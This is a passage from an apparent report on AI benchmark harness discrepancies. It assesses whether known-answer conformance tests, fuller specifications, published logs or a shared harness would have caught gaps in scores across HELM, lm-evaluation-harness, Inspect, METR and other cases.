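HELM's recipe for Entity-Matching used a fixed random seed, whose only purpose is to give everyone the same examples. The code drew different examples because the order of the rows had changed, as Batzner and colleagues found. Anyone could have found this fault in seconds, without running a model, by comparing the code's examples with HELM's published list. If HELM had published only the seed, the case for calling this a fault would be weaker, since nobody could say which sample was the right one.

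### Harnesses that could each pass their own specification

In 2023, lm-evaluation-harness would have failed a conformance test that used Berkeley's MMLU code as the reference. But nobody had formally made that code the reference, and the harness's design of scoring whole answers was defensible.

The cause is also less certain than later accounts suggest. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt templates and answer extraction, but that version of lm-evaluation-harness compared probabilities and didn't extract answers. Hugging Face mentions, but didn't investigate, the possibility that the five worked examples came in a different order. Testing the layers separately would have helped identify the cause. A test vector of fixed option probabilities contains no prompt, so a harness that fails it has a different scoring rule, whatever else differs.

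The three-package comparison is a harder case for certification. lm-evaluation-harness could pass a test that requires full-answer scoring, Inspect could pass one that requires lettered options, and their TruthfulQA scores would still be 21.7 points apart. Users can't always remove the differences. Li and colleagues point out that the packages fix some choices in task code, so changing them means editing the installed package.

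A certificate labeled only "TruthfulQA" would therefore mislead people. Certificates would need to include the task version, and the two versions should have different names so that nobody compares their scores by accident. lm-evaluation-harness already uses the name TruthfulQA-MC1 for its version.

This verdict assumes that prompts and scoring, rather than the different items, explain most of the gap. The study didn't establish this, but a separate check supports it. Li and colleagues scored three overlapping 80% subsamples of their TruthfulQA items, and no score moved by more than 3.8 points.

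Certification would do even less to prevent the XSTest discrepancies if it still permitted a wide range of settings. Li and colleagues used a single harness, which could apply all 48 configurations correctly and pass every test. An evaluator could then pick the configuration that ranks a favoured model first and truthfully say that the score came from a certified harness.

The specification would have to narrow the settings considerably to prevent this. Removing the step-by-step prompt and the highest temperature leaves 27 configurations, which still produce five of the six orderings. Li and colleagues also compared four configurations that combined two prompts with two scoring methods, with no worked examples or random sampling. On four of the five benchmarks, there was at least one pair of models in which each model scored higher in two of the four configurations. Four configurations are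 too few to show how often rankings flip, but two permitted prompts and two permitted scoring methods can be enough to leave the winner undecided. The benchmark's creators would need to name one configuration, preferably before they know which model it favours.

HELM produced empty completions because it followed the recipe, which said to stop at the first line break. If the specification copied the recipe, the expected answer for a recorded reply that starts with a line break would be an empty string, and HELM would pass. It would fail only if the specification said to ignore leading line breaks. But whoever wrote the test would at least have had to look at that empty string and ask whether it made sense.

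### Reporting rules, machines and inference software

The vectors for the three reporting rules are easy to write once somebody has chosen the rule. τ-bench's creators would have to say whether an agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state but makes unexpected calls. MLE-Bench's creators would have to define a pass. On SWE-bench, no reporting rule should remove the remaining 13.3 points, because Agentless did solve more tasks than SWE-agent.

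Resource limits are harder to test. A scripted session could use all the memory the specification guarantees and check that the machine doesn't stop it. This would show whether the limit is in force, but not whether it's high enough for a real agent, which may install larger packages than the script's author expected.

Some benchmarks don't have a known answer that stays the same across machines. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which an agent has to make a program faster, and reran their reference patches on several machines. In all three benchmarks, some of these patches made the program slower in at least one rerun. A harness with no fault in its code could therefore fail a test based on a reference patch because of the machine it ran on.

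To catch discrepancies caused by inference software, the test has to record the tokens that reach the model, because the inference library may change the text it receives from the harness. The specification would also have to list every sampling setting. Tests on an open reference model could then show whether the remaining differences stay within the equivalence margin.

### Differences that conforming harnesses would keep

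A prompt test on SQuAD 2.0 would have shown three different prompts, but each institute had sent the prompt it meant to send. Labeling the scores with those prompts would have been useful, but failing two of the institutes for using a different prompt would have defeated the purpose of the comparison.

METR's paired comparison was already the relevant live test, but it didn't establish the cause of the difference. Across all five models, 51 tasks had higher scores under Vivaria and 31 had higher scores under Inspect, but only three of the 170 tasks showed a significant difference individually, no more than chance would produce. A broken grader would more likely cause large differences on a few tasks, so the pattern fits METR's suspicion about the scaffold but doesn't prove it. METR could test this by running Vivaria's scaffold inside Inspect, much as the developer who ported scBench did with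 mini-SWE-agent.

No conformance test can remove the spread in the LiveMCPBench scores, because it arose across 23 runs of the same setup. But a test suite would probably have caught a different problem with the harness. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that its default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, while the benchmark's paper recommends a stronger model. A captured request to the judge would show the mismatch. They think the weaker judge may add to the instability, but they didn't try the recommended one, so switching judges might leave the spread much as it was.

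### Two out of sixteen

The tests would have caught 2 of the 16 discrepancies outright and another 11 only if the specification settled a choice. They would have missed the other 3. These totals depend partly on how one divides the cases, because the GSM8K gap fills two rows and the 16 rows come from nine sources.

The count can't be generalised to all discrepancies, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and published. A fault that lowers a score by three points on a benchmark that only one organisation runs would probably go unnoticed. The list therefore probably has too few coding errors, which the tests handle best. It probably also has too few cases of chance variation, since hardly anyone writes a paper about two runs that differed by three points. These two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good data on which is larger.

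The verdicts also benefit from hindsight, because it's easy to design a vector for a fault that someone has already explained. The eight faults in Li and colleagues' own harness give some idea of how much this matters. The prompt and the eight recorded replies for the bleach question would have found none of them. The prompt is too short to reach the length limit, for example, and so are the replies to expose the faulty answer extraction. These are the vectors that would have been needed:

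| Fault in the older harness | Vector that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Cut off the end of prompts longer than 2,048 tokens | A longer prompt |
| Searched only the first 64 to 96 characters of a reply for some verdicts | A long reply with the verdict at the end |
| Could insert the start-of-text marker twice | A prompt compared token by token |
| Used a classifier's label where human labels were missing | A list of items with the correct answers |
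| Reversed the direction of 84% of CrowS-Pairs items | A list of items with the correct answers |
| Would have mishandled an empty answer option | An empty option |
| Used a non-standard formula in the statistical analysis | None, since this happens outside the harness |
| Left an unused placeholder in a template | None, since the final prompt was the same |

Five ordinary additions would therefore expose six of the eight faults. One of them, the answer-key check, fills a gap in the five-layer design, which tests the prompt and the marking but not whether the harness has loaded the right answers. The BBQ bug in lm-evaluation-harness was a similar mistake.

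A live comparison of average scores might have missed most of this. After Li and colleagues fixed the faults, Qwen's average fell by 0.6 points, Mistral's fell by 1.0 and Yi's rose by 3.5, even though individual scores moved by as much as 51 points. With a 2-point equivalence margin, only Yi's average would have shown a problem.

### Does the specification do all the work?

Eleven of the sixteen verdicts depend on someone writing a better specification. A sceptic could reasonably say that once that specification exists, competent developers will follow it and tests will add little. The history of MMLU supports this, because EleutherAI's community matched the Berkeley scores without a shared test suite once it had decided which code to match. The cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues checked support it too, because missing rules were twelve times as common as clear departures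 from a written rule.

Li and colleagues' three-package comparison appears to be evidence against this objection, because the same stated settings gave very different scores. Those settings left out the scoring method, however, so a sceptic can fairly answer that a complete specification would have removed the difference. But nobody can tell whether a specification is complete just by reading it. If two developers implement it independently and get different results on a test vector, they have found a gap in it.

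Better evidence for testing comes from people who knew exactly what their software should do but were wrong about what it did. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of mistakes in benchmark audits, describes an experiment that varied prompt formats to see how scores would respond. When the researchers checked the changes with an older prompt-building function, only 0.2% of them on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ left the prompt unchanged. With the function the scorer used for multiple-choice questions, 100% left it unchanged on both benchmarks. Anyone who trusted the first check would have concluded that format doesn't affect scores, when the new formats had never reached the model. The instructions were clear, so a more detailed specification wouldn't have helped, but comparing the prompts the harness actually sent would have exposed the fault immediately.

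*Auditing the Audit* also acknowledges an unfixed fault. When the options have labels such as "(A)" and "(B)", the first token of each can be identical, presumably because it is the opening bracket. A rule such as "choose the option whose first token is most probable" can't separate these options, even though it sounds complete. A developer would discover this on the first test vector with bracketed letters.

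So the sceptic is mostly right about the largest gaps in the table, which come from choices that nobody had settled. The objection is much weaker for silent faults, such as the GSM8K parser, the truncated prompts and the format changes that never took effect. Testing also adds little work once a rule exists. A committee may need several meetings to agree on how to score "B or D", but after that it takes only a minute to add the reply and its score to a table of test cases.

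### Joint debugging, published logs and a shared harness

The three institutes fixed their GSM8K gap by joint debugging, without any conformance tests. Joint debugging doesn't require anyone to predict the fault, and it covers the whole evaluation, including the staff's choices. The institutes also came away with ideas for avoiding another dispute, such as registering the method before a test begins.

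But joint debugging can start only when a second team has run the same benchmark, which is rare, and both teams are willing to share their work. Unless someone saves the misread replies as test vectors, the repair helps only the teams involved, and another developer could later write the same faulty parser.

Published logs let outsiders do some of this work later. They are the best remedy for the reporting-rule cases, because a reader with the individual results can calculate the score under either rule without anyone having to settle which is right. Logs also revealed both HELM problems. Storage is rarely an obstacle for question-answering benchmarks. Masters and colleagues' 28,084 MMLU records take up 51 megabytes, or about 2 kilobytes each. Agent records can be much larger, and those from one set of multi-agent runs average 4 megabytes.

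The main weakness of logs is that somebody has to read them, usually after people have relied on the score. Logs also often lack the information that would explain a difference. Batzner and colleagues concede that their format can reveal a discrepancy without showing its cause, and 98% of the results in their database don't identify the inference platform. Masters and colleagues found that most public releases of agent results keep only the final outputs. Some safety test logs contain instructions for causing serious harm, so developers may have to remove parts or restrict access. The rollout cards that Masters and colleagues propose allow for this and record what is missing.

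Harness Lab, a tool built by Vaghasiya and colleagues, makes logs easier to use by lining up two runs of a benchmark and finding the first turn at which they diverge. It can also rerun failed cases and merge the new results with the old ones. This is useful after a server crash, but rerunning every failure while keeping every success can only raise the score, so the reporting rule needs to specify which failures can be rerun.

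If everyone had used the same version of the same package, the MMLU gap and the gaps between the three packages wouldn't have existed. The SQuAD and XSTest differences would remain, because they arise from settings that users choose, and so would the effects of machines, inference software and chance.

Moving to a shared harness can also make old scores impossible to compare with new ones. When METR adopted Inspect and updated its tasks, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Maintainers may also pay less attention to the shared package over time, as has happened with HELM.

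The greater risk is that agreement will hide errors. Every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard went through the same code in 2023, and users questioned the LLaMA scores only because Meta's own score came from different code. If Meta had used lm-evaluation-harness too, the scores would have matched and nobody would have disputed them. If the field settles on one harness, it will lose this accidental check and need known-answer tests more than it would with several.
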